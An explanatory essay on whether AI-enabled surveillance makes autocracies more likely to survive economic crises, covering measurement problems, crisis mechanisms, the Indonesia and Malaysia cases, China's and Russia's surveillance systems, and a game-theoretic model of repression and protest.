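# AI-enabled surveillance and the survival of autocracies in economic crises

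## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Economic crises have often preceded the fall of autocracies. When a currency collapses or output drops, people who have lost jobs and savings protest. Ministers and generals start to doubt that the ruler can still pay and protect them, and some change sides. But many autocracies survive such crises. Governments that can watch their populations through cameras, phones and social media may be able to stop this sequence early, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made such surveillance much cheaper. Whether AI has also made autocracies more likely to survive an economic crisis is a narrower question, and people often answer it with evidence about something else.

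The answer matters to many people because 6.1 billion, 75 percent of the world's population, lived under authoritarian rule in 2025, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *Tyranny Tracker* (2026). About half of them lived under hybrid regimes, which hold elections but tilt them heavily towards the incumbent. Eleven African governments have together paid more than $2 billion for AI-powered surveillance, according to a March 2026 study described in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common assumption that AI favours autocracies because no court or parliament restrains how rulers use it. If that assumption were right, and heavily monitored autocracies stopped falling in economic crises, one of the main ways in which such governments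 end would disappear. The extreme case is lock-in, in which a political order lasts for centuries or longer with almost no chance of change.

### The terms

An autocracy is a country whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. A country that holds elections can still be an autocracy. Singapore votes regularly, for example, but *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) includes it among the autocracies it studies.

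A regime is the group that rules, together with its rules for choosing leaders. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, illustrate this with Iran. The shah's monarchy was one regime and the clerical government that overthrew it in 1979 is another, although the country was an autocracy throughout. When Ruhollah Khomeini died, the clerical regime continued under Ali Khamenei. Khamenei has since died, and his son Mojtaba now leads. Mahoutchi (2026), in *The Phantom Leadership*, an article on an Iranian opposition site, considers Mojtaba's position precarious. A regime can outlive a leader, and a state, with its territory, ministries and army, can outlive a regime.

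Regime collapse is the end of a regime by coup, uprising, election, war or other means. Tunisia's regime collapsed in January 2011, when Zine Ben Ali fled after weeks of protest and members of the old elite helped move the country towards democracy. Egypt's regime, by contrast, survived the assassination of Anwar Sadat by Islamists in 1981, and Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, succeeded him. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies after the Second World War brought a change of regime. The most important measure below is the collapse rate, the probability that a regime standing at the start of a year falls during it.

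An economic crisis here means a sharp fall in output, or a currency, debt, banking or inflation crisis. Indonesia had several of these at once in 1998, when the rupiah had lost most of its value and output fell by about 13 percent. Researchers differ on what counts as a crisis, and a result for recessions need not hold for inflation crises.

Digital repression is the use of the internet, social media and related technology to monitor, censor, cut off or punish opponents. Cambodia's government did most of this within about two years. A fraudulent election in July 2013 led thousands of people to protest, and over the next few months the government temporarily blocked Facebook and shut internet cafes in Siem Reap province. In late 2014 it set up a "Cyber War Team" to look for anti-government activity online.

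AI-enabled surveillance is the part of digital repression in which software identifies people, sorts messages or predicts behaviour. The standard example is a camera system that matches the faces of passers-by against a police list. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) tracked four types: facial recognition, "smart city" sensor networks, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media. Much digital repression falls outside this category, including internet shutdowns, which involve no surveillance. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Kazakhstan's government tried to make every internet user install a browser certificate that would have let officials read encrypted traffic. That is surveillance, but it would be AI-enabled only if software then analysed the traffic.

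Hopes and fears about AI mostly concern preventive repression, meaning action against opponents before they mobilise, rather than force against a protest already under way. Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, make a similar distinction. They class internet shutdowns and blocked accounts as ways to reduce an existing threat, and mass surveillance as a way to prevent future opposition, partly because people who know the state is watching may never start opposing it.

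### Three claims that sound like one

Calling a monitored autocracy "resilient" may mean that surveillance reduces protest, that it lowers the risk of regime collapse in general, or that it reduces how much an economic crisis raises that risk. Only the third claim is about resilience to crises.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Protest is only one of the ways dictatorships fall: Frantz and colleagues calculate that it toppled 23 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, elections about the same share, and coups about nine percent. A ruler who prevents protests can still lose office in a coup. Longer rule also does not imply resilience. Surveillance might help a regime catch plotters equally well in good years and bad, which would lengthen its rule without reducing the damage from a crisis. It could also do almost nothing in ordinary years, when few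 people want to rebel, and a great deal in a crisis. An average over all years would then greatly understate its effect in a crisis, since most years are not crisis years.

### The claim as an equation

The third claim fits on one line:

collapse = a + b(shock) + c(surveillance) + d(shock × surveillance)

Collapse is the yearly collapse rate. For simplicity, let shock be 1 in a crisis year and 0 otherwise, and let surveillance be 1 for a heavily monitored country and 0 for a lightly monitored one. Then a is the collapse rate of a lightly monitored regime in an ordinary year, b is what a crisis adds to that regime's risk, and c is the difference that heavy surveillance makes in an ordinary year. The last term, d, applies only when a crisis and heavy surveillance occur together. It is the interaction effect, the amount by which surveillance changes the effect of the shock. A crisis adds b to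 the risk of a lightly monitored regime and b + d to that of a heavily monitored one, so it raises the heavily monitored regime's risk by less only if d is negative. The general claim about longer rule mostly concerns c.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Yearly collapse rate (invented) | Low surveillance | High surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 3% | 2% |
| Crisis | 10% | 5% |

Here a is 3 percent, b is 7 percentage points and c is minus 1. A crisis adds 7 points under low surveillance but only 3 under high surveillance, so d is minus 4. If the bottom right cell were 9 percent instead of 5, surveillance would still lower the risk by a point in both crisis and normal years, and regimes that use it would still last longer. But a crisis would add 7 points in both columns, so d would be zero and the third claim would be false.

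Studying crises alone is not enough to estimate d, which requires all four cells of the table. Someone who looks only at the crisis row may credit the whole gap between 10 percent and 5 percent to resilience, although one of those five points also exists in ordinary years.

The result can also depend on whether a study compares collapse rates in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose surveillance cuts the collapse rate by a third whatever the state of the economy, so that 3 percent becomes 2 and 10 percent becomes about 6.7. In percentage points, d is then roughly minus 2.3, which looks like resilience, even though surveillance works no better in a crisis than at any other time. Comparing ratios is a stricter test. The original table passes it too, since a crisis multiplies the collapse rate by 3.3 in the left column and by 2.5 in the right, but a real estimate might pass only one of the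 two tests.

### What the data measure

Much of the cross-country research measures repression with data from the Digital Society Project, a survey in which specialists on each country rate its government year by year. The current release, Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues' *Digital Society Project Dataset v8* (2026), covers 179 countries from 2000 to 2025. Usually five or more experts answer each question. One question is how often the government shuts down domestic internet access, with five possible answers from "extremely often" to "never, or almost never". A statistical model combines the experts' answers into a single score with a margin of uncertainty. Mechkova and colleagues warn in the accompanying *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (2026) that scores can shift slightly from one release to the next, and that scores from three or fewer experts are too unreliable to use as point estimates.

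Most of the survey's questions about government control concern filtering, censorship and shutdowns. One asks how much political content on social media the government monitors, and none asks about cameras, facial recognition or AI. Indices built from the survey have the same limits. Frantz and colleagues combine six items, one of them on monitoring, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* combines eight, also with one on monitoring. A finding that "digital repression" reduces protest may therefore mostly reflect internet shutdowns, which take little technical skill. Eritrea and Tajikistan score higher on digital repression than their technical capacity would suggest, and Frantz and colleagues presume that blunt tools of this sort are the reason. The monitoring item is also hard to study alone, because Frantz and colleagues' six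 items rise and fall together so closely (their reliability score is 0.943 out of a maximum of 1) that statistical methods can hardly separate their effects.

Feldstein's index comes closer to measuring AI surveillance. The 2022 version, the *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index*, uses public sources to list 97 countries whose governments have acquired such systems. But a government that has acquired a system may not run it well, and 52 of the 97 countries are democracies, so acquisition is weak evidence of repression.

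According to *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis* (2023), expert ratings identify censorship more effectively than remote measurement in very repressive countries, where outsiders can verify little.

To measure collapse, researchers need lists of regimes with start and end dates. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Under their rules, a regime ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when force removes the government and a different regime follows, or when the rulers themselves change who may lead or decide policy.

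Older studies often used democratisation as a stand-in for collapse, which misses the more than half of collapses in which one dictatorship replaces another. This problem most affects research on economic crises. Adam Przeworski and his coauthors concluded that crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues reply that the underlying data show only that crises do not raise the odds of democracy. Those data would not record a collapse in which a crisis led one junta to replace another. Frantz and colleagues extended the regime list to 2017, two years before Feldstein published his first index of AI surveillance. Bjørnskov and Rode's list, available through the Quality of Government Institute, runs to 2024 and records coups, but it builds on a classification of countries as democracies or dictatorships, so it shows less directly when one autocratic regime replaces another.

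The third kind of data a test needs is protest counts. The Mass Mobilization Project records more than 10,000 protests against governments in 162 countries between 1990 and 2018, each with at least 50 participants. It also records protesters' demands, including those about wages and prices, which helps identify economic grievances. Compilers of such counts depend heavily on news reports, so a government that silences journalists can lower the count without preventing any protests.

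Prevention complicates the counts in another way. In *Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) distinguish preventive repression from the beatings and arrests that come after a crowd has formed, and show in a formal model that prevention makes protest less predictable. Beatings and arrests are visible, but the effects of preventive repression can look like contentment. An MIT economist makes a related point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), arguing that autocracies with better tools for chilling unrest in advance may look less violent.

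### Why cause is hard to establish

Threatened regimes buy more surveillance, so it can look useless or harmful even where it works. In Cambodia, the digital crackdown followed the protests. Anti-government protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and had fallen to one by 2017, which Frantz and colleagues interpret as evidence that repression worked. Anyone looking only at 2013 and 2014 would see repression and protest rising together and might conclude that blocking Facebook causes unrest.

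The opposite error is just as easy to make. A rich government with a disciplined party and a loyal army can afford the best equipment, but it would probably have survived without it. Researchers can then mistakenly credit its survival to its cameras. There is no general way to know which of the two biases is larger.

The interaction effect has its own version of the problem. A government in a deep crisis may stop paying for software and staff, while one in a mild crisis keeps paying. The heavily monitored countries in the crisis row would then have the milder crises, and d would be negative even if surveillance did nothing. Political trouble can also cause the economic trouble, as when investors pull their money out because they expect the regime to fall.

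Some of these problems can be fixed. Experts who rated Tunisia for 2011 knew that Ben Ali had fallen, and their scores for digital repression dropped sharply that year. Matching those scores with the same year's outcome would make low repression look like a cause of the collapse. Frantz and colleagues therefore match each year's outcome with the previous year's repression score. The lag does not help when a government expects trouble and buys surveillance technology in advance. Comparing a regime with itself over time removes lasting differences such as geography or founding ideology, but not a threat that grows from one year to the next. A more convincing test would use external shocks, such as a fall in the world price of a country's main export, and differences in surveillance unrelated to how threatened the rulers felt.

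Even a well-designed study would have few collapses to analyze. Frantz and colleagues count 41 regime collapses from 2001 to 2017, a rate of 3.8 percent a year, which implies roughly 1,080 regime-years. If one year in ten were a crisis year and half the regimes were heavily monitored, the bottom right cell of the table would hold about 54 regime-years and, at the invented rate of 5 percent, two or three collapses. One more coup would raise that cell's collapse rate by nearly two percentage points. Protests are far more common, with at least one occurring in 58 percent of regime-years in the same sample, which is probably one reason so much of the research is about the protest claim.

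## How economic crises bring autocracies down, and why they often do not

An economic crisis endangers an autocracy most visibly through protest. It can also set the people who run the regime against each other, or leave the government without the money to pay them. These dangers usually arrive together. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos presided over rapid growth for most of his rule, but a series of crises between 1983 and 1986 ruined businesses and drove up unemployment and poverty, and protests grew. In February 1986 the defence minister and a senior general turned against Marcos, crowds gathered around their headquarters to protect them, and he fled within days.

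### From crisis to collapse

*Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown* (Krishnarajan 2018) divides the path from crisis to breakdown into four steps. People become discontented with the economy. They blame the regime. Some of them protest, take up arms or plot a coup. The regime fails to resist them and falls.

Each step can fail. People may blame speculators or foreign creditors, and governments encourage them to. Turkey's government, for example, called the country's 2018 currency crisis "economic terrorism". People may also blame an employer or a local official, as Chinese workers often do when they protest over unpaid wages. Or they may blame the regime but stay at home, because anyone who protests alone is likely to be arrested. A crisis makes this last problem easier to overcome, because people who can see that others are suffering too have more reason to expect them to join a protest.

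An economic crisis can also turn a regime's own insiders against it. Generals see their budgets cut and businessmen see their banks fail. Insiders also disagree about who should bear the losses, and how they divide depends on the kind of crisis, according to Pavlova (2021), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Financial Crises*. A currency collapse hurts firms with foreign debts but helps exporters. A default on government debt hurts bondholders but frees money for public employees. In a banking crisis, insiders fight over which banks to rescue with taxpayers' money. The losing side may defect to the opposition or back a coup.

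Large protests can also encourage insiders to attempt a coup. Plotters do not want to seize power and then face a hostile crowd, and large protests suggest that the public might accept a change of ruler. Harsh repression can also push officers toward a coup. Krishnarajan gives two reasons: a ruler who relies on the army to control the public becomes dependent on it, and officers who do not want to shoot at crowds may prefer to remove the ruler.

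The third way a crisis can bring down an autocracy is by leaving the government short of money. An autocrat buys loyalty with salaries, contracts and cheap credit, and a recession shrinks the revenue that pays for them just as more people need buying off. Foreign loans can fill the gap for a while, but when lenders stop lending, the ruler can no longer afford patronage or repression. Houle, Kayser and Xiang gave this explanation for their finding that heavily indebted autocracies were more likely to become democracies.

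This route is hard to separate from the other two because recessions cause hardship and empty the treasury at the same time. One way to separate them is to look at cases where spending is squeezed without a recession. An unsigned 2026 essay, *Why Economic Crises Do Not Always Topple Autocrats*, describes a study by Aaskoven and Grundholm of autocracies that adopted legal limits on deficits and debt between 1987 and 2016. The risk of breakdown rose for about two years as patronage tightened, then fell well below its old level once credit became easier to obtain. The early rise is consistent with money mattering in its own right.

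Sometimes a regime changes with no opponent involved. *Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within* argues that a crisis can give leaders an opening to change the regime in a direction they already wanted. For example, elected presidents have used crises to seize dictatorial powers. When autocrats rewrite their own rules this way, it can count as a collapse, so some collapses after a crisis are not defeats for the people in charge.

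### How much a crisis raises the risk

Krishnarajan found the large statistical studies almost evenly divided on whether economic crises lead to breakdown, although political scientists have often treated the link as settled. Of the four studies he lists on the breakdown of autocracies, two found a robust effect, one found mixed results and one found no effect. Studies of coups were divided in much the same way.

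He thinks part of the reason is that most researchers measure a crisis by the yearly growth rate. If output falls by 10 percent one year, 8 percent the next and 6 percent the year after, the growth rate improves each year while the country becomes 22 percent poorer. A growth rate of 4 percent can mean a boom or the first year after a disaster. When he repeated a well-known study of coups with better measures, long slumps, in which output stays below its earlier peak, and inflation crises were the most destabilising. Short shocks and currency, banking and debt crises mattered less. This fits the idea that discontent takes time to build and that inflation reaches nearly everyone.

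Pavlova studied only financial crises. Her data cover 341 of them in 97 autocracies between 1960 and 2011: 181 currency crises, 93 debt crises and 67 banking crises. A currency crisis is a fall in the exchange rate of more than 15 percent in a year. The table gives her raw yearly collapse rates, then the rates her regression implies for a regime that would otherwise face the ordinary risk of 3.8 percent.

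| Type of crisis | Raw rate | With controls, except growth | With controls, including growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Currency | 8.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Debt | 9.6% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Banking | 11.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The controls include income, oil and gas revenue, and the type and age of the regime. The last column probably underestimates the total effect of a financial crisis, because it holds growth constant and so leaves out the harm done through recession, one of the main ways such a crisis hurts people. In that column, the figure for currency crises is not statistically distinguishable from the ordinary risk, which suggests that they endanger regimes mainly by causing recessions. The margins of error are wide. For banking crises, the figure in the last column could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 percent.

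A financial crisis seems to multiply the yearly risk of collapse by between one and a half and three. Most regimes still survive, and in a slightly larger sample only 18 percent of crises coincided with a collapse. These crises lasted a little over two and a half years on average, and at the ordinary rate about 10 percent of regimes would have fallen in that time even without a crisis.

Debt crises were associated with transitions to democracy, and banking crises with the replacement of one autocracy by another. One possible explanation is that default mostly empties the treasury, while a banking collapse mostly divides regime insiders. Pavlova suspects, however, that divisions within the elite may instead cause banking crises, because investors leave when they see the elite splitting. She lags her crisis data by a year but acknowledges that this cannot rule out investors acting in anticipation,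 and she makes no causal claim.

Other researchers have tried to solve this problem by using only the part of a slump that comes from outside the country's politics. For example, Argentina's military regime fell in 1983 amid an economic crisis that was partly its own fault and partly the result of foreign lenders withdrawing credit, and this kind of analysis would use only the foreign part. Krishnarajan isolates the outside part using the state of the world economy, and others have used commodity prices or the weather. Their results are also mixed. Bazzi and Blattman found no reliable effect of commodity price shocks on coups, and Burke found no consistent link between growth and the forcible removal of leaders, but Kim did find an effect on coups using rainfall and temperature.

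The clearest evidence that economic downturns bring autocracies down concerns democratisation. Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone used rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004 to estimate that a temporary 1 percent fall in income raised the probability of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. Paul Burke and Andrew Leigh, using weather and commodity prices in 154 countries, also found that slower growth made moves towards democracy more likely. Neither result covers crises that replaced one dictator with another. Rainfall is also an imperfect way to isolate the effect of income, since it can affect politics directly, for instance by keeping people off the streets.

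In data on autocracies since 1875, Krishnarajan finds that economic crises have a much weaker effect on the forcible removal of leaders after the 1960s. This may be the most important result for the question of surveillance, though Krishnarajan reports it almost in passing. The change began decades before anyone had facial recognition, so facial recognition cannot explain it. Anyone who credits cameras for today's autocrats surviving crises more easily than those of the 1930s has to explain why the trend is so much older.

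### What helps a regime survive

The large growth in income from oil, gas and minerals is one possible explanation for the older trend. Krishnarajan compared autocracies from 1875 to 2014, measuring a crisis by how far income per person had dropped below its average for the previous five years. In a crisis, leaders with little resource revenue faced a markedly higher risk of forcible removal, while those with plenty were largely protected. The money let them keep paying supporters, expand repression and borrow abroad. Aid, remittances and loans from friendly powers such as China may have the same effect.

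He studies the fall of leaders, which is not always the fall of a regime. Resource income is also less steady than this argument requires. For an oil exporter, a fall in the oil price is often the crisis itself, and Venezuela's regime looked weakest when oil was cheap.

Mesquita et al. reach a similar conclusion about threats of revolution. Such threats made autocrats more likely to lose office, and leaders with aid or resource rents were the best placed to survive them. In their account, a threatened ruler can provide more public goods, so that fewer people want a revolution, or cut back the goods that help people organise one, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Digital repression is an example of the second response, and resource money can pay for both.

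Party organisation matters at least as much as money. A ruling party gives ambitious people careers that depend on the regime's survival, and gives the leadership a way to settle disputes and watch or recruit local opponents. Officers in a military regime can return to their military careers, and often hand over power when they cannot agree on how to handle a crisis. Pavlova estimates that a regime's yearly risk of collapse, otherwise 3.8 percent, is about 1 percent if a party runs it and about 10 percent if the army does. Both differences are larger than the effect of any single type of financial crisis.

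These averages cover all years, though, so they show that party regimes last longer but not whether a crisis damages them less than it damages other regimes.

Elections let a ruler reward supporters and learn where the opposition is strong, but they also give opponents a date on which to mobilise. Krishnarajan and a co-author studied 128 countries that held contested elections between 1952 and 2013. Elections held during economic crises raised the risk of coup attempts for two to three years afterwards, while elections held in good times lowered it. In autocracies, crisis elections appeared to have this effect because rulers who feared losing votes used more repression, which carries the risks from the army described above.

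Pavlova disagrees about the timing. In her study of debt crises from 1946 to 2010, autocracies with competitive elections were more likely to collapse than others, whether or not an election fell due during the crisis. The regimes tended to fall by force, and only military regimes lost power at the ballot box during a debt crisis. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Pavlova counts collapses of autocracies while the other study counts coup attempts, including those in democracies. Both suggest that a crisis election endangers a regime less through the vote itself than through the opposition that competitive politics allows.

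Control over the economy can also save a regime by letting it decide who pays for the crisis. In Pavlova's study of currency crises, autocracies that stopped money from leaving the country were more likely to survive than those that chose the kind of austerity the International Monetary Fund (IMF) usually prescribes. Autocracies were most at risk when they let capital move freely and had promised to keep the currency stable. Capital controls give a government time because it does not have to raise interest rates to keep investors from fleeing, so it can continue to lend to its allies and spend on its voters.

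### Indonesia and Malaysia after 1997

The Asian financial crisis struck two neighbouring autocracies that had both grown fast for decades and held regular elections that the ruling party always won. Suharto had ruled Indonesia since the 1960s and Mahathir Mohamad had led Malaysia since 1981. Foreign money left both countries in 1997 and their currencies fell sharply. Suharto lost power within a year, but Mahathir stayed in office until he chose to retire in 2003.

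Indonesia borrowed from the IMF and then wavered over the conditions. In May 1998 the government raised fuel prices. Security forces shot four students dead at a university in Jakarta. In the riots that followed, more than a thousand people died and crowds looted shops and homes, many belonging to the ethnic Chinese minority. Students occupied the parliament. The speaker, a loyalist, called on Suharto to resign, and 14 ministers refused to serve in a new cabinet. He stepped down on 21 May. Hardship, money and insiders all contributed to his fall, but the insiders' defections mattered most in the last few days.

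Malaysia's government split as well. The finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, favoured austerity, but Mahathir did not. At the start of September 1998 Mahathir restricted the movement of capital, fixed the exchange rate and dismissed Anwar, whom the police soon arrested. Tens of thousands protested, but the ruling coalition kept its two-thirds majority in the 1999 election and remained in power until voters removed it in 2018.

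The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky explains why Suharto fell and Mahathir survived by looking at who supported each regime. Suharto relied on two groups of businessmen. One had ties to the army and owned assets that it could not move, and the other, mostly ethnic Chinese, could send its capital to Singapore. Capital controls would have helped the first group but trapped the second group's money, so the government kept changing its policies. Mahathir's main supporters were Malay business owners and ordinary Malay voters, neither of whom needed to move money abroad. Both could accept controls and cheap credit, and foreign investors bore much of the cost.

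This account is persuasive, but a comparison of two countries cannot prove it. Indonesia's crisis was much deeper than Malaysia's, where output fell by about 7 percent in 1998, roughly half of Indonesia's loss. Malaysia also imposed its controls after the worst of the capital flight, shortly before the whole region began to recover. And a government confident enough to defy investors and jail its finance minister may have been in less danger to begin with.

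Neither outcome seems to have depended on how well the police could watch the public. Suharto's army had a network of officers reaching down to the villages, but he still fell once his own ministers stopped cooperating.

### How autocracies fall now

Frantz and colleagues conclude that protests have replaced coups as the main threat to dictatorships. They count 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third of them to coups and 16 percent to protests. Of the regimes that fell from 2001 to 2017, 23 percent fell to protests and only 9 percent to coups.

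Protests toppled about 32 regimes in the 55 years to 2000 and nine or ten in the next 17 years, or a little more than one every two years in both periods. Coups fell from more than one a year to about one every four years. Protest became relatively more important because coups became much rarer.

The figures may still understate the role of protest. Rulers often call elections because of protests, and Frantz and colleagues give Guinea in 2010, Egypt in 2012 and Mali in 2013 as examples. If a regime loses such an election, its fall is counted under elections rather than protest.

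This shift from coups to mass protest is one of the better reasons to expect surveillance to matter. Software that picks out faces in a square or sorts messages by topic is good at finding people who organise crowds. It would have been less useful against the typical threat of the 1960s, a few colonels who already knew each other and controlled the radio station. Autocracies that fall to protest are also more likely to become democracies. In figures that Pavlova cites for 1950 to 2012, 45 percent of the autocrats whom mass movements removed gave way to a democracy, almost five times the proportion for coups. A tool that prevented only falls by protest would therefore affect what replaces autocracies as well as how long they last.

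Preventing protest could also have only a limited effect on how often autocracies collapse. If surveillance had stopped every collapse by protest between 2001 and 2017 and changed nothing else, the yearly collapse rate would have fallen from 3.8 percent to about 2.9 percent. If it had also stopped every collapse by election, which generously assumes that protests lay behind them all, the rate would have been about 2 percent. Even then, roughly half the collapses would still have happened, through coups, wars, foreign invasions and rulers changing their own regimes.

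Indirect effects could make the true figure higher or lower. If coup plotters wait for mass protests before they act, a regime that prevents protests will also face fewer coups. But coups could become common again if protest stopped being a practical way to remove a ruler, since an economic crisis would still give generals and ministers reasons to want him gone.

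## How surveillance is meant to prevent protest, and where it fails

Protests are hard to start, because most people who would like to protest will do so only if enough others do. Police can easily arrest one person but not ten thousand. A government that finds or frightens the first few protesters in time may never have to deal with the rest.

### Why a few people matter

The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this point in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of a hundred, but ten people are enough to show it. In a group of ten people angry with the government, Ana will protest whatever anyone else does. Ben will join once he sees one protester, Carla once she sees two, and so on up to the tenth person, who needs to see nine. When Ana goes out, Ben joins her, then Carla, until all ten are protesting.

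Suppose the police detain Ben the night before. Ana goes out alone. Carla needs to see two protesters and sees only one, so she stays at home, and so does everyone after her. One arrest has shrunk the protest from ten people to one. The police could get the same result by frightening Ben until he wanted to see three others first. They could also frighten everybody slightly, so that each of the ten wants one more companion than before. Then even Ana waits for somebody else, and nobody goes out.

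An economic crisis makes protest harder to prevent. Suppose lost savings make all ten people bolder, so that each needs one companion fewer. Ana and Ben now go out without waiting for anyone, and Carla needs to see only one protester. If the police detain only Ben, Carla still joins Ana, Dan joins them, and the protest grows to nine people. To prevent this, the police must detain Carla as well. If each person needed two companions fewer, the police would have to make three arrests. Surveillance that is just good enough in ordinary times can therefore fail in a crisis, even if it works as well as before.

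Real police also have to find Ben, who has not done anything yet and may not know himself how many people he would want around him.

### From camera to arrest

To prevent protest, the police collect information, attach names to it, decide who looks dangerous, and then warn or arrest those people. AI has changed some of these stages much more than others. Most of the evidence comes from China, which has the largest surveillance system.

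China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people (Weber 2025, *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*). It also has more mobile phones than citizens, and buying a SIM card requires a national identity card, so a phone's location usually reveals where a named person is. Collecting this data does not require AI, but police forces have long collected more than they could read. East Germany's secret police had that problem, and so did China's, as NetAskari explains in *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*.

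Security agencies use AI mainly to process the communications they collect. Speech recognition turns phone calls into text, and language models can sort and summarise the text in bulk. Wang's *China's security state sells an AI dream* reports that iFlytek, a speech recognition company, told police officers at a Beijing conference that its software supported 202 Chinese dialects. Coverage is still poor for languages with few speakers. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that most commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly and that companies have little reason to improve them, so the Chinese government is backing models of its own.

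Identifying someone means attaching a name to a face, a phone or an account. Passengers on the Moscow metro can pay by showing their faces to a camera, and the police use the same system, Sfera, to find people they are looking for. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many Muscovites who had protested before also reported arrests shortly before major holidays, before anyone had gathered.

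Chinese firms sell newer cameras that match faces and also let an officer search video by typing a description such as "woman in a red hat", according to Security Today's *China is building the world’s largest AI-powered surveillance system*. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports that local governments are fitting millions of old cameras with similar software. Both articles summarise an investigation by the *Financial Times*, which reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents. Police also merge their records. A state-owned company won a $2 million contract to build profiles of phone users in the city of Dongguan from their movements, deliveries and contacts. DW reports that NetAskari found a demonstration version of a police tracking system for the city of Zhangjiakou, which held real data and which he could easily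 open.

Language models have also made it cheap to identify people who write under false names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to a model that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. A human investigator might need hours for each. The success rate would probably be lower for careful dissidents, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to identify, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge.

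Flagging a threat is harder, because the software has to predict what someone might do. Much of the evidence on this stage comes from sales pitches and plans. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a Chinese patent for a system that takes in sound, video and official reports, alerts the police as an incident begins, and reviews recordings of any incident it missed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officers when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. The proposal did not define "high-risk", and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built the system. Wang found it hard to tell which of the products at the Beijing conference worked.

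Language models seem to help detect coded speech. Older filters searched for keywords, which people avoid by using slang. iFlytek says its software can infer when a caller is talking indirectly about a crime. AI now does much of China's online censorship, but Ryan and colleagues found from more than 100 job advertisements for censors that companies still hire people for their cultural and political judgement.

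Some surveillance systems do little prediction. In Xinjiang, the police's Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers biometric, medical, utility and location data on Uyghurs, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determine whom the police detain.

Someone then has to visit, warn or arrest the person, and AI has helped least with this stage. Weber accepts the political scientist Minxin Pei's argument that China depends on millions of informers and on officers who knock on doors, but expects drones and robots to take over some of the work. Software alone can do little more than block services, for example by stopping a train ticket from working.

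OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on operations against critics of the government. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and locally run Chinese models for monitoring and profiling, along with older methods such as making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. OpenAI matched some of the online activity to real posts but could not check the rest. An operation that needs this many people, even with AI, depends on their obedience, and police sometimes refuse orders.

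### A contest between two sides

New technology helps protesters as well as police. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a mathematical model to work out which effect wins. It has two players, a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, and the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The government's effort gives it a chance S(r) of stopping the opposition before it can organise. If that fails, the opposition has a chance G(p) of bringing the government down. The chance that the government falls is therefore

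[1 − S(r)] × G(p)

Each side wants to win and pays for its effort. Better technology makes effort cheaper for both.

The government does more to prevent organising when it expects more of it, while the opposition organises less when it expects more prevention, because its effort is more likely to be wasted. Better technology therefore always leads to more preventive repression and a better chance of stopping the opposition early. This is true even of technology that helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the threat. The opposition's effort can rise or fall.

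Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with simple functions: S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and costs of r²/(2t) for the government and p²/(2t) for the opposition, where t is the level of technology. The government's effort then settles at t²/(1 + t²), the opposition's at t/(1 + t²), and the chance that the government falls at t/(1 + t²)².

| Technology (t) | Chance of stopping the opposition early | Opposition's effort | Chance the government falls |
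|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

In Dragu and Lupu's model, better technology at first endangers the government because the opposition gains more from it, but past a technology level of about 0.58 the risk falls. They describe this as the point at which fear of repression makes the opposition try less, but in their formulas that happens only at a level of 1. Between the two levels, the opposition tries harder as technology improves, even though the government becomes safer.

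Facial recognition is of little use to protesters, so a version of the model in which technology helps only the government may fit AI-enabled surveillance better. In that version, the government's chance of falling is 1/(1 + t)², which drops as technology improves. A government that can choose its technologies will welcome tools of this kind and block those that only help people organise.

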